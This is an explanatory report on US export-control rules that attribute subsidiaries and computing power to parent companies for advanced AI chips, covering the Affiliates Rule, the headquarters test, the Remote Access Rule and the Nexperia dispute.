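# Ownership and control thresholds for attributing subsidiaries and computing power to a parent company under export controls

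## Why export controls look past the company that receives the chips

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on most commercial items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since October 2022, BIS has used these rules to limit China's access to the chips used to train and run advanced AI models.

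Export controls apply to companies, which can own other companies, so BIS needs a way to decide when a buyer in Singapore counts as part of a group in Shanghai. It has used percentage ownership, the location of the group's ultimate parent and, most recently, who uses the computing power.

### What a license requirement is

This permission is called a license. When the EAR require one, the exporter applies to BIS, describes the goods and the parties, and waits for an answer. Shipping without a required license can bring civil or criminal penalties. For some transactions, BIS has written standing permissions, called license exceptions, so the exporter does not have to apply.

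BIS can approve exports that require a license, and the likelihood of approval depends on its review policy. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case" review the outcome is open. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS moved Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips bound for China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Applicants must show, among other things, that the Chinese purchaser screens its own customers and that the product has passed independent testing in the United States.

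The requirement also applies after goods leave the United States. BIS regulates "reexports" from one foreign country to another, transfers within a foreign country, and some products that foreign companies make abroad with US technology. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes two settlements over such transactions. The German company Bosch agreed to a penalty of about $36 million for sending foreign-made sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates. Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chip-making machines, agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a restricted Chinese customer, without a license.

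### Which chips, which places, which names

The controlled chips fall mainly under classification number 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. BIS decides which chips to control largely by total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. Most of the controlled chips are data center processors such as Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200, which are far more powerful than an ordinary laptop chip.

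Whether a sale of such a chip needs a license depends partly on the destination. The most important group of destinations here is BIS's Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The National Law Review (2026) counts 22, including China, Russia and Iran. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. Macau is outside the group, but the chip rules add it by name. Advanced chips also need a license for various countries in groups D:1 and D:4 and, since November 2026, for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a raised risk that chips will be diverted.

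A license requirement can also apply to a named party. The Entity List, which BIS first published in February 1997, covers foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals to which exports need a license. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes the Treasury adds parties by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. To add a party, the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or may well do so.

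Here, a "listed company" is one on the Entity List or another covered US restricted-party list, not one listed on a stock exchange. The license requirement applies when the listed company is the purchaser, an intermediary that receives the goods, the final recipient or the end user. The requirement is often much broader than the chip controls. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), many entries cover every item subject to the EAR, including goods that could otherwise go to the same country without a license. Other entries are narrower, so exporters have to read each one.

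### Equity, votes and control

When people say that one company "owns" another, they may mean that it has equity, voting power or control. Equity is the share of a company's capital that an investor holds, which usually comes with a claim on the profits. Voting power is the share of votes the investor can cast at shareholders' meetings. Control is the power to direct what the company does, whether through votes, board appointments or a contract. In a simple company with one class of shares, the distinction doesn't matter, because an investor with 60 percent of the equity also has 60 percent of the votes and picks the board.

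One party can own most of a company's equity while a second holds most of the votes and a third decides who uses its chips. Suppose a data center company has 1,000 shares. An investment fund holds 600 ordinary shares with one vote each, and the founder holds the other 400, which carry ten votes each. The fund has 60 percent of the equity but only 600 of the 4,600 votes, or 13 percent, and the founder has the other 87 percent. A lender holds no shares, but its loan agreement lets it appoint three of the five directors and approve every large customer, so it decides who gets to use the chips.

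The rules rely heavily on ownership percentages partly because an exporter can look up a shareholding far more easily than a clause in a private loan agreement, though a regulator worried about diversion would presumably care most about the lender. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued in September 2025, extends restrictions on listed companies to foreign companies in which they own 50 percent or more. Board seats or management rights do not by themselves bring a company under the rule, as the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* points out.

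### The subsidiary as a separate legal person

Company law starts from the principle that a company is a legal person separate from its shareholders. A subsidiary, meaning a company that another company owns or controls, signs its own contracts, owes its own debts and owns its own equipment. If it buys a thousand chips, they belong to the subsidiary, and the parent owns shares in the subsidiary rather than the chips themselves. A branch, by contrast, is an office of the same legal person, even if it operates under a different name.

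BIS based its treatment of the Entity List on this distinction. Under what it called the "legally distinct" standard, a listing covered the named company and its branches, including any that traded under a different name. It did not cover separately incorporated subsidiaries, parents or sister companies (other subsidiaries of the same parent) unless BIS listed them too. In an older version of its public guidance, BIS told exporters that these companies "are legally distinct from listed entities". The current version drops that sentence but keeps the rule that a listing does not in itself extend to them.

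That result is the law on 6 December 2026. The Affiliates Rule replaced the legally distinct standard for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, before BIS suspended the rule.

The standard never allowed every sale to an unlisted subsidiary. A subsidiary that acts as an agent, front or shell to obtain what its listed parent could not is probably breaking the EAR, and a seller who knowingly helps may be too. BIS encourages anyone selling to a listed company's affiliate to check that the affiliate really is a separate legal entity and that the goods will not end up with the listed company. Sharing an address with a listed company is a warning sign that the seller has to resolve. These restrictions depend on what the subsidiary does with the goods and what the seller knows. An unlisted subsidiary that bought equipment for its own business and kept it was treated as an ordinary customer, even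 if a listed company owned every share.

In the Affiliates Rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), BIS objected to restricting only the listed companies themselves, because they could set up new foreign companies to get around their listing. BIS would then have to find each new company, take it through the committee and publish another rule, and by then there might be others. Registering a company is quick and cheap, while listing one requires a vote by several government departments.

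The old standard did have an advantage, because an exporter could get a fairly clear answer by screening a customer's name against a public list. BIS concedes that tracing ownership may take more time and money than checking names, especially when a listed company is privately held and little about its holdings is public.

### A Shanghai company and its Singapore subsidiary

If export controls looked only at the company that receives the chips, a Chinese company could avoid them by ordering through a foreign subsidiary, which is a separate legal person. Lanhai, an imaginary AI company in Shanghai, wants 2,000 Nvidia H100 processors, but it cannot have them shipped to China without a license that BIS is unlikely to grant. So it incorporates Lanhai Singapore, holds all the shares, and has the new company order the chips for a data center in Singapore. Lanhai's engineers then use the chips remotely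 from Shanghai.

This would probably have worked under the chip controls of October 2022, which depended largely on whether the goods were going to China. Lanhai Singapore was a Singaporean company that was not on any list, and the equipment it bought stayed in Singapore.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) closed this route with a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023. The rule added a headquarters test, which requires a license for advanced chips if the buyer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the buyer is located elsewhere. The regulation's example, a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider located abroad, is very similar to Lanhai Singapore.

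Lanhai could still rent computing power. An independent Malaysian firm with no Chinese owner could buy the 2,000 processors for its own data center and sell Lanhai time on them over the internet, and Lanhai would not receive any chips. BIS had once advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and describes the new rules as a significant exception to it. The National Law Review connects this kind of rental with the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips, though it adds that some of those chips were probably smuggled onward to China.

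BIS responded in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Remote Access Rule. An exporter now needs a license for advanced chips if it knows the chips are going to a foreign data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. The 2,000 processors in the example total nearly 32 million TPP.

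BIS also says that part of this was already the law. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS reads the 2023 rule to mean that chips were "for" a Chinese company if that company bought them, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of the data center's computing power. Many firms had evidently read the rule more narrowly. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for everything in the new rule, because the agency had earlier backed a bill in Congress to grant it power over remote access. The bill has not become law.

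The headquarters test still leaves a gap because it covers only the advanced chips and related items. Suppose Lanhai is on the Entity List, under an entry that covers all items subject to the EAR, and Lanhai Singapore wants US networking equipment that is not an advanced computing item and needs no license for export to Singapore. Because Lanhai Singapore is unlisted and legally distinct, its parent's listing does not extend to it while the Affiliates Rule is suspended.

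### Three separate questions

The rules that caught up with Lanhai ask different things, and it is easy to run them together.

- Who owns the buyer? This is the question in the Affiliates Rule, and it matters only if the owners are listed companies.
- Where is the top company based? This is the headquarters test. The ultimate parent need not be on any list, since an address in a D:5 country or Macau is enough.
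- Whose computing power is it? The Remote Access Rule asks this of data centers, and a data center's customers may have no ownership link to it at all.

Tests based on ownership, ultimate parent and customer can give different results for the same company. For example, a listed Chinese company might own 30 percent of a Malaysian data center operator, and a Malaysian group the other 70 percent. The operator rents most of its capacity, well above the 12 million TPP line, to an AI laboratory in Beijing. Its ultimate parent is Malaysian, and the Chinese stake is below 50 percent, so it would fall outside the Affiliates Rule even if that rule were in force. It still needs licensed chips because of its customer in Beijing.

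If the two shareholdings were swapped and the operator rented only to Malaysian hospitals, the computing power would no longer go to anyone in China. But the ultimate parent would presumably be the Chinese shareholder, so advanced chips would need a license under the headquarters test. The operator would also become a covered affiliate (an unlisted foreign company restricted because of its owners) if the Affiliates Rule returned.

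### Rule changes from October 2022 to November 2026

The status at the end of each line is that of 6 December 2026.

- 7 October 2022: BIS releases its first controls on advanced AI chips for China. In force, with many amendments.
- 17 November 2023: The headquarters test takes effect and the chip controls extend to more countries. In force, as amended.
- 4 April 2024: BIS clarifies in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) that limits on license exceptions apply to D:5- and Macau-headquartered companies wherever they are. In force, as amended.
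- 2 October 2024: BIS creates an advance approval for trusted data centers in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). Removed in November 2026.
- 5 December 2024: BIS widens its controls on foreign-made items in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In force, as amended.
- 15 January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, with a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips. Never enforced, now rescinded.
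- 16 January 2025: BIS sets checks for chip foundries and packaging firms in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). In force, tightened in November 2026.
- 13 May 2025: BIS promises to withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Carried out in November 2026.
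- 29 September 2025: The Affiliates Rule takes effect. Suspended.
- 10 November 2025: BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for one year, by a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Since extended.
- 15 January 2026: Case-by-case review begins for the H200 and similar chips bound for China. In force.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it still enforces the headquarters test. The test is in force.
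- 10 July 2026: BIS announces license-free chips for the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there. In force; other recipients there need a license.
- 9 November 2026: BIS extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule through 10 January 2027, without changing the rule, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports. Suspension in force.
- 19 November 2026: The Remote Access Rule takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. In force, with public comments open until January 2027.

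## The 50 percent ownership test for affiliates of listed companies

The Affiliates Rule restricts a foreign company because of who owns it, even if the company itself is not listed. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments, and it applied for six weeks in the autumn of 2025. BIS has not changed the text since, so exporters would face the same rule if it took effect again in January 2027.

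### Whose ownership counts

An owner counts if it is on one of three US lists:

- The Entity List.
- The Military End-User (MEU) List, on which BIS names foreign military organizations and companies that support them. These parties need a license only for a specified set of items.
- Part of the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps of people and companies whose property it has frozen. BIS counts only those that OFAC listed under certain programs. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) gives these as the programs on Russia, Belarus, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, narcotics and criminal networks.

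BIS did not apply the 50 percent rule to companies on the Unverified List or under denial orders. The Unverified List names companies for which BIS could not complete a check on how they used exported goods, but BIS may still be able to check their subsidiaries. For denial orders, which take away a company's export privileges, BIS already has a separate procedure for notifying related companies and letting them respond. BIS asked the public whether it should extend the rule to both groups.

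The rule applies only if the owner is named on a list. A company that supplies a foreign army may meet BIS's definition of a military end user without appearing on the MEU List, in which case the rule does not cover its subsidiaries unless they meet the definition themselves. According to BIS guidance summarized in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, a hospital that belongs to a listed military body is covered even if it does no military work, but one that belongs to an unlisted military body is not automatically covered.

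The 50 percent rule also has an exception for addresses. BIS puts some addresses, often the offices of firms that register companies for clients, on the Entity List because many suspicious shipments pass through them. Anyone operating at such an address needs a license to receive controlled goods, but the restriction does not extend to companies they own elsewhere.

The rule also affected branches, which are part of the listed company rather than separate subsidiaries. According to the rule's preamble in the Federal Register, the old standard covered a branch only in the country where BIS had listed the company. If a listed Chinese company had a sales office in Malaysia, the restrictions didn't apply to the office unless BIS listed it too or the seller knew that the goods were meant for China. The Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to such offices. ArentFox Schiff could find this change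 only in an explanatory table, and asked readers to let it know if they found it in the regulations.

The Malaysian office's status during the suspension is unclear. The guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security reissued in November 2025 describes branches as part of the listed company and applies each entry to the company wherever it is located. This is hard to reconcile with the preamble's account of the old standard. A careful seller would probably treat the office as listed.

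### Counting to 50 percent

A foreign company is a covered affiliate if listed companies own 50 percent or more of it, "directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate". The test therefore also counts stakes held through intermediate companies and adds together the stakes of different listed companies.

The Affiliates Rule covers a foreign company if a listed company owns half or more of it. Many corporate joint ventures split the shares equally so that neither partner can outvote the other, and a test of majority ownership would miss them. Under the rule, a foreign joint venture split 50-50 between a listed Chinese company and an American one is a covered affiliate.

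Ownership can be indirect. BIS gives the example of Company C, in which two listed companies hold 35 and 15 percent. Those stakes total 50 percent, so Company C is restricted even though it is on no list. Company C owns half of Company D, so Company D is restricted too. The test is applied at each step in the chain, and a company that meets the threshold counts as a restricted owner at the next step.

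BIS also adds together the stakes of different listed owners (aggregation). Two Entity List companies with stakes of 30 and 20 percent together meet the threshold, as the National Law Review notes. The owners do not have to be related or act together. They can also be on different lists, since the rule refers to owners restricted under "some combination" of the three lists.

The table applies the test to some imaginary buyers.

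| Who owns the buyer | Where the buyer is | Covered affiliate? |
|---|---|---|
| A listed company 50%, a US company 50% | Mexico | Yes |
| Two listed companies 30% and 20%, other investors 50% | Malaysia | Yes |
| A listed company 49%, an unlisted one 51% | Malaysia | No, but the seller should investigate |
| A listed company 20%, with the right to appoint the whole board; an unlisted fund 80% | Malaysia | No, but the seller should investigate |
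| A listed company 100% | California | No |

The rule applies only to foreign companies, so it does not cover the Californian company. The Entity List itself contains no US persons. A listed company's American subsidiary can therefore buy US equipment in the United States, but it needs a license to send that equipment to its parent if the parent's entry covers it.

The rule does not cover a buyer just because a listed company appoints its whole board, since control alone does not count. Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) and ArentFox Schiff both report BIS guidance to this effect. However, BIS said that a large minority stake or overlapping boards are warning signs that should make a seller look more closely.

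BIS did not define "owned" in the rule's amendments. This matters when one shareholder has most of the equity and another has most of the votes. The word most naturally refers to equity, since BIS says that control is not the test.

BIS enforces these license requirements on a strict liability basis, so a seller can violate them without knowing who owns its customer, though what it knew affects the size of the penalty. If the seller knows that a listed company holds shares in the customer but doesn't know how many, it must find out, obtain a license or find a license exception that applies.

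### Which owner's restrictions apply

Once a company meets the test, BIS has to decide which restrictions apply to it, because Entity List entries differ in the items they cover and in how BIS reviews license applications.

Under BIS's "rule of most restrictiveness", an affiliate owned by several listed companies takes the strictest license requirement, the strictest review policy and the narrowest access to license exceptions that apply to any of them. In the example of Company C, the 35 percent owner needs a license for all items and faces a presumption of denial. The 15 percent owner needs a license only for items on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of specifically controlled goods and technology, and gets case-by-case review. Company C takes the stricter terms of the 35 percent owner, and BIS says the result would be the same if the two shareholdings were reversed.

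The size of a stake therefore matters only for reaching the threshold. Suppose one listed company with a narrow entry owns 49 percent of a manufacturer in Vietnam, and an unrelated listed company with the strictest kind of entry buys 1 percent. The purchase makes the manufacturer a covered affiliate, and suppliers then need a license to send it anything subject to the EAR, which BIS will presumably refuse. BIS's own examples are less extreme, but this result follows from the rule's wording.

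License exceptions work the same way. The Belarusian company JSC Integral is on the Entity List, but exporters can use an exception for some shipments to it because of its work on the International Space Station. They could use the same exception for a foreign company in which JSC Integral holds half the shares. The exception would not be available if a second listed company without the exception were also an owner and the two together held half or more.

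An owner's status under a foreign direct product rule can also pass to the companies it owns. These rules bring certain goods made outside the United States under the EAR because their makers used US technology, software or equipment. Several apply only when the buyer is a listed company with a particular footnote on the Entity List. BIS introduced footnote 4, for example, with the October 2022 chip controls to mark Chinese organizations it connects with supercomputing. These footnotes matter for AI hardware because factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips.

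In BIS's example, one listed company owns 35 percent of Company G and another owns 15 percent. The first has a footnote 3 designation, which is for military buyers in Russia and Belarus, and the second has a footnote 1 designation, which has different criteria. BIS applies both sets of criteria, so a foreign-made product needs a license to go to Company G if it meets either set. An affiliate can therefore face wider restrictions than any of its owners.

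### How an affiliate can be excluded

A covered affiliate is not on the Entity List, so it cannot ask BIS for removal, but it can ask for a change to its owner's entry. The committee that runs the list may amend the entry to exempt all of the owner's affiliates, or one named company, from the Affiliates Rule. To do so, it must find no significant risk that the affiliate will divert goods to its owner.

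The affiliate sends its reasons in writing to the committee's chair. Under BIS's general guidance, such requests should be in English and include supporting documents, and the committee has 30 days to review each request after an internal BIS review with no stated time limit. The committee's vote must be unanimous. Restrictions stay in place until BIS publishes the change in the Federal Register. An affiliate with several listed owners would apparently need a change to each owner's entry.

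BIS expected only about 35 exclusion requests a year. That seems low for a rule that covers foreign affiliates of every company on the Entity List, but a foreign company may well prefer to buy from a non-American supplier rather than make a case about its shareholders to five government departments.

A seller could also apply for an ordinary license. The application had to name the listed owners, give their percentages and explain how the applicant had calculated them. If BIS found that the stakes totaled less than 50 percent, it would return the application with a note that no license was necessary.

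### Where the test came from

BIS took the test from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). When OFAC puts someone on the SDN List, it freezes any of their property that is in the United States or held by US persons, and bars US persons from dealing in it. A listed person could otherwise avoid the freeze by moving assets into a company, so OFAC's 50 percent rule also freezes the company's property if people or entities whose property is frozen own half of it or more. BIS based its guidelines on OFAC guidance of August 2014, in which OFAC began to add separate owners' stakes together.

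BIS gave practical reasons for borrowing the 50 percent test from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Exporters already had to check whether their customers had owners whose assets OFAC had frozen, and commercial data firms already sold the necessary ownership research. A single standard for both agencies would also be easier to follow.

The same method applies, but a company may not be able to reuse its existing research. An exporter that had checked its Chinese customers for SDN owners would have had no reason to record stakes held by Entity List companies, which are often large industrial groups with many subsidiaries.

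A more basic problem is that BIS borrowed the test from a rule with a different purpose. OFAC's rule is about property. If two sanctioned owners each hold a quarter of a company, half of its value belongs to people whose assets the government wants to freeze, so it makes sense to add their stakes together. BIS writes that its own rule is instead about diversion, the risk that goods will pass from the affiliate to its listed owner. Two unrelated listed shareholders with 30 and 20 percent may have no way of getting hold of a company's equipment, yet the test covers that company. A single listed shareholder with 40 percent and a friendly board might have little trouble getting the equipment, but that stake is too small to meet the test.

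BIS seems to have known that a 50 percent ownership test could miss some risky companies. It kept the committee's power to list companies below the threshold individually, told exporters to be cautious about large minority stakes, and asked the public whether the threshold should be lower. A test based on control might have matched the risk better, but exporters would have had to read shareholder agreements that they usually cannot see.

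### What the test adds for AI chips

The Affiliates Rule changes less for the most advanced chips than for other goods. Under the headquarters test, subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is Chinese already need a license for those chips wherever they are located, even if no company in the group is listed. Having a listed owner would mainly make approval less likely, since most Entity List entries carry a presumption of denial.

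The rule matters more for the rest of the data center. It would close the gap that let Lanhai Singapore, the imaginary subsidiary of a listed Shanghai company, buy US networking equipment without a license. It would also close that gap for ordinary servers, software, and chips that fall below the performance thresholds.

The 50 percent test also covers companies with no Chinese parent. Suppose two listed Chinese companies own 30 and 20 percent of a data center operator in Thailand, and a Thai group owns the other half and runs the business. The Thai group would probably count as the ultimate parent, so the headquarters test would not apply, but the operator would be a covered affiliate. If a listed company is based in the United Arab Emirates, its subsidiary would be in a similar position, because the Emirates are not in Country Group D:5.

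Without the 50 percent rule, BIS has to name each subsidiary. It put Inspur Group, a major Chinese server maker, on the Entity List in March 2023, but under the legally distinct standard, the group's separately incorporated subsidiaries could keep buying. In March 2025, BIS listed six of them, five in China and one in Taiwan, in connection with supercomputers for the Chinese military.

An automatic test would have only partly handled this case. The most important of the six was Inspur Electronic Information, the group's server business, which trades on the Shenzhen stock exchange. Inspur Group was its largest shareholder but held only about a third of the shares. Unless other listed companies held enough to bring the total to half, the Affiliates Rule would not have applied to it in 2023, and BIS would still have had to list it by name. After that, the rule would have covered any foreign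 company in which Inspur Electronic Information held half or more, without further listings.

### Six weeks in force

BIS published the Affiliates Rule for public inspection on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the same day. Goods already on their way to a port could continue if they arrived by 29 October. BIS also issued a temporary general license that allowed shipments involving covered affiliates to allied and friendly countries, including the Netherlands and Singapore. It also allowed shipments almost anywhere else if the affiliate was a joint venture with an unrestricted partner from the United States or one of those countries. The general license lifted only the new ownership restrictions, so a chip that needed a license for another reason still needed one.

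The rule gave two expiry dates for this permission, 28 November in one place and 1 December in others. The discrepancy had no effect because BIS suspended the whole rule before either date.

The US government shut down two days after the rule took effect and did not reopen until 12 November. ArentFox Schiff remarked that BIS's instructions for license applications would be more useful once the government reopened and began to process applications. Companies therefore had little prospect of getting the newly required licenses for nearly the whole time the Affiliates Rule was in effect.

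### Nexperia and Wingtech

The best-known company to fall under the rule was Nexperia, a Dutch manufacturer of simple chips, such as diodes and transistors, that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech owned Nexperia. BIS had put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, which did not affect Nexperia under the old standard, but on 29 September 2025 Nexperia became a covered affiliate.

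The next day, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to give himself power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia. The government said it was worried about how the company was run and about losing important technology and production in Europe. By 7 October the Enterprise Chamber, the Amsterdam court that deals with disputes inside companies, had suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive and placed almost all of Nexperia's shares under independent management.

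China had responded on 4 October by stopping exports from Nexperia's factories in China, where the company packaged most of its chips. Carmakers in Europe, Japan and elsewhere warned of shortages, and some cut production. China began to allow exports again after the trade agreement at the end of October, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, but the court's measures remained. On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation of the company and kept Zhang's suspension in place.

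The Dutch order concerning Nexperia came one day after the Affiliates Rule, but the Dutch government denied acting under American pressure and had reasons of its own. However, documents from the court case show that US officials had discussed the coming rule with the Dutch in June and had said that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to qualify for an exemption.

Replacing the chief executive could not have taken Nexperia below the threshold, because the rule is based on ownership and Wingtech still had its economic interest. The change could have helped only with Nexperia's case for exclusion, because the committee considers the risk of diversion when deciding such cases. In the meantime, the temporary license would have covered most shipments to Nexperia's sites in Europe, but not those to its factory in China.

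### China's own 50 percent test

On 9 October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, China's commerce ministry announced new controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, chip-making equipment and many other products. China refines most of the world's supply.

The controls resembled American ones in several ways. They covered some goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, much as the foreign direct product rules cover goods made with US technology. They also had an ownership test. The ministry said it would in principle refuse applications to export to companies on China's export control list and watch list, and to subsidiaries in which those companies held 50 percent or more.

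China's test was shorter than BIS's and did not specify how to treat several listed owners or ownership through a chain of companies. Still, for a few weeks it seemed that manufacturers might have to check their customers' shareholders against both countries' lists.

Presidents Trump and Xi reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China agreed to suspend its October controls, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) reports that China also agreed to issue general licenses for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to US users and their suppliers. In return, the United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule.

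### The suspension, and what comes back

BIS carried out the American side of the agreement with a second rule, effective 10 November 2025. The rule removed all of the Affiliates Rule's changes from the regulations for a year and provided for their return on 10 November 2026. BIS said in the Federal Register notice that it would continue evaluating the national security interests during that year.

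The two governments extended the truce before its year ended. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the extension on 24 September 2026 according to Mondaq, or a day earlier according to the National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). BIS published nothing for the next six weeks, so exporters did not know whether the extension covered the Affiliates Rule. BIS filed the extension of the rule's suspension on 5 November, five days before the rule was due to return.

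BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no policy reason for the extra two months and makes no changes to the rule. The obvious explanation, noted in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), is that the new date matches the end of the truce.

The document gives the suspension's end date as both "through" and "until" 10 January 2027, and the National Law Review expects the rule to take effect on the 10th. However, BIS also used "until" for the first suspension, which was to last until 9 November, with the rule returning on the 10th. If "until" has the same meaning here, the suspension covers all of 10 January and the rule returns on the 11th. A company exporting on 10 January may want to confirm the date with BIS.

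If BIS does nothing, the rule returns without a new vote, notice or comment period. Dechert reads the extension the same way. Everything described above would apply again, including aggregation, the rule of most restrictiveness and the wider foreign direct product rules. Crowell & Moring says the seller's duty to investigate a known listed shareholder has continued throughout the suspension. However, that duty was in the Affiliates Rule's amendments to part 732 of the EAR, which BIS's notices suspend.

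The temporary general license may be the exception. Its text would come back with an expiry date in 2025, so it would be useless unless BIS set a new one. When the rule first took effect, exporters could expect about two months of partial relief, but they may have none in January 2027.

### Loophole or overreach

BIS argues that the old standard let a listed company keep buying through subsidiaries, and that naming them one at a time could never be fast enough to prevent this. In its announcement, BIS (2025) also noted that exporters can always apply for a license, though it said the usual policy for listed parties is a presumption of denial.

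Exporters and their lawyers object mainly to the extra work and the uncertainty. The government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines the main US restricted-party lists, does not include affiliates that are restricted only because of who owns them, so under the rule exporters can no longer rely on it alone. ArentFox Schiff asks how much research BIS expects when nothing about a customer looks suspicious, and what BIS will do with an application if BIS can't determine the ownership either. The firm hopes that a small exporter can submit just the results of an internet search.

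BIS estimated that the rule would produce 245 more license applications a year. If this is right, the added paperwork would be small for an agency of its size. But the estimate leaves out the checks on customers who turn out to have no listed owner, which would take most of the effort. It also leaves out sales that companies abandon because they expect to be refused a license.

The objection about cost is strongest for ordinary goods and small exporters. A firm selling laboratory pumps to a factory in Thailand may have no experience researching corporate ownership, and under strict liability an honest mistake is still a violation. The objection is much weaker for AI chips, because an order for several thousand data center processors is worth tens of millions of dollars, and the seller can afford to find out who owns the buyer.

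The US government gave up the rule within six weeks in exchange for rare earths, which weakens the loophole argument. The loophole may still have been important, since the supply of rare earths was presumably valuable too. But because the rule was part of a trade deal, companies planning for January have to follow the trade talks as closely as the regulations. BIS has not yet responded to the 29 public comments on the original rule, including those on its question of whether 50 percent is too high. It says it will consider them in a future rulemaking.

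## The test of where the ultimate parent is headquartered

The headquarters test for advanced chips depends only on whether the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. It therefore covers the foreign subsidiaries of a Chinese company even if BIS has never named that company. The Affiliates Rule does not cover them, because it depends on a list. The headquarters test has been in force since November 2023, though many exporters were unsure of this for a year. The section of the EAR that contains the test does not define "parent".

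### The 2023 rule

According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), the October 2023 rule required a license for chips going to most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, whoever bought them. Elsewhere, the seller needed one only under the headquarters test. Malaysia and Singapore were in none of the three groups, so a seller needed a license to supply a Chinese-owned subsidiary there only because of where its parent was headquartered.

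The location of the parent's headquarters also affected applications for countries where every buyer needed a license. For example, BIS presumed it would approve chip exports to Saudi Arabia unless the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

BIS applied the same test to chips made outside the United States, which came under the EAR anywhere in the world if they were for a company that the test covered. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* describes a note that applied this rule even when the company was only the purchaser or an intermediary.

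The test does not cover chips delivered inside the United States. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) explain that even a worldwide control does not cover shipments into the country, because the EAR do not define them as exports or reexports. The test therefore does not stop a Chinese group's Californian subsidiary from buying H100s for a data center in California.

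### A year of confusion

BIS first put the test in § 744.23 of the EAR. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips, such as the H100, to § 742.6. These chips fall under paragraph .a of 3A090 and 4A090. Section 742.6 now required a license for them worldwide, so a separate requirement for Chinese-owned buyers seemed unnecessary. The test for less powerful chips (paragraph .b) and for high-bandwidth memory (3A090.c), the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, stayed in § 744.23.

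In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements. An exporter who looked up the H100 found no headquarters test in § 744.23 and, in § 742.6, a worldwide license requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce. The exporter could easily have concluded that a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia could now buy H100s without a license. Mondaq (2026) describes industry-wide confusion about how to apply the promise.

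The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement still applied. Its promise covered only requirements added by the AI Diffusion Rule, and the headquarters test was older than that rule. In June, *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (BIS, 2026) confirmed that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing the most powerful chips.

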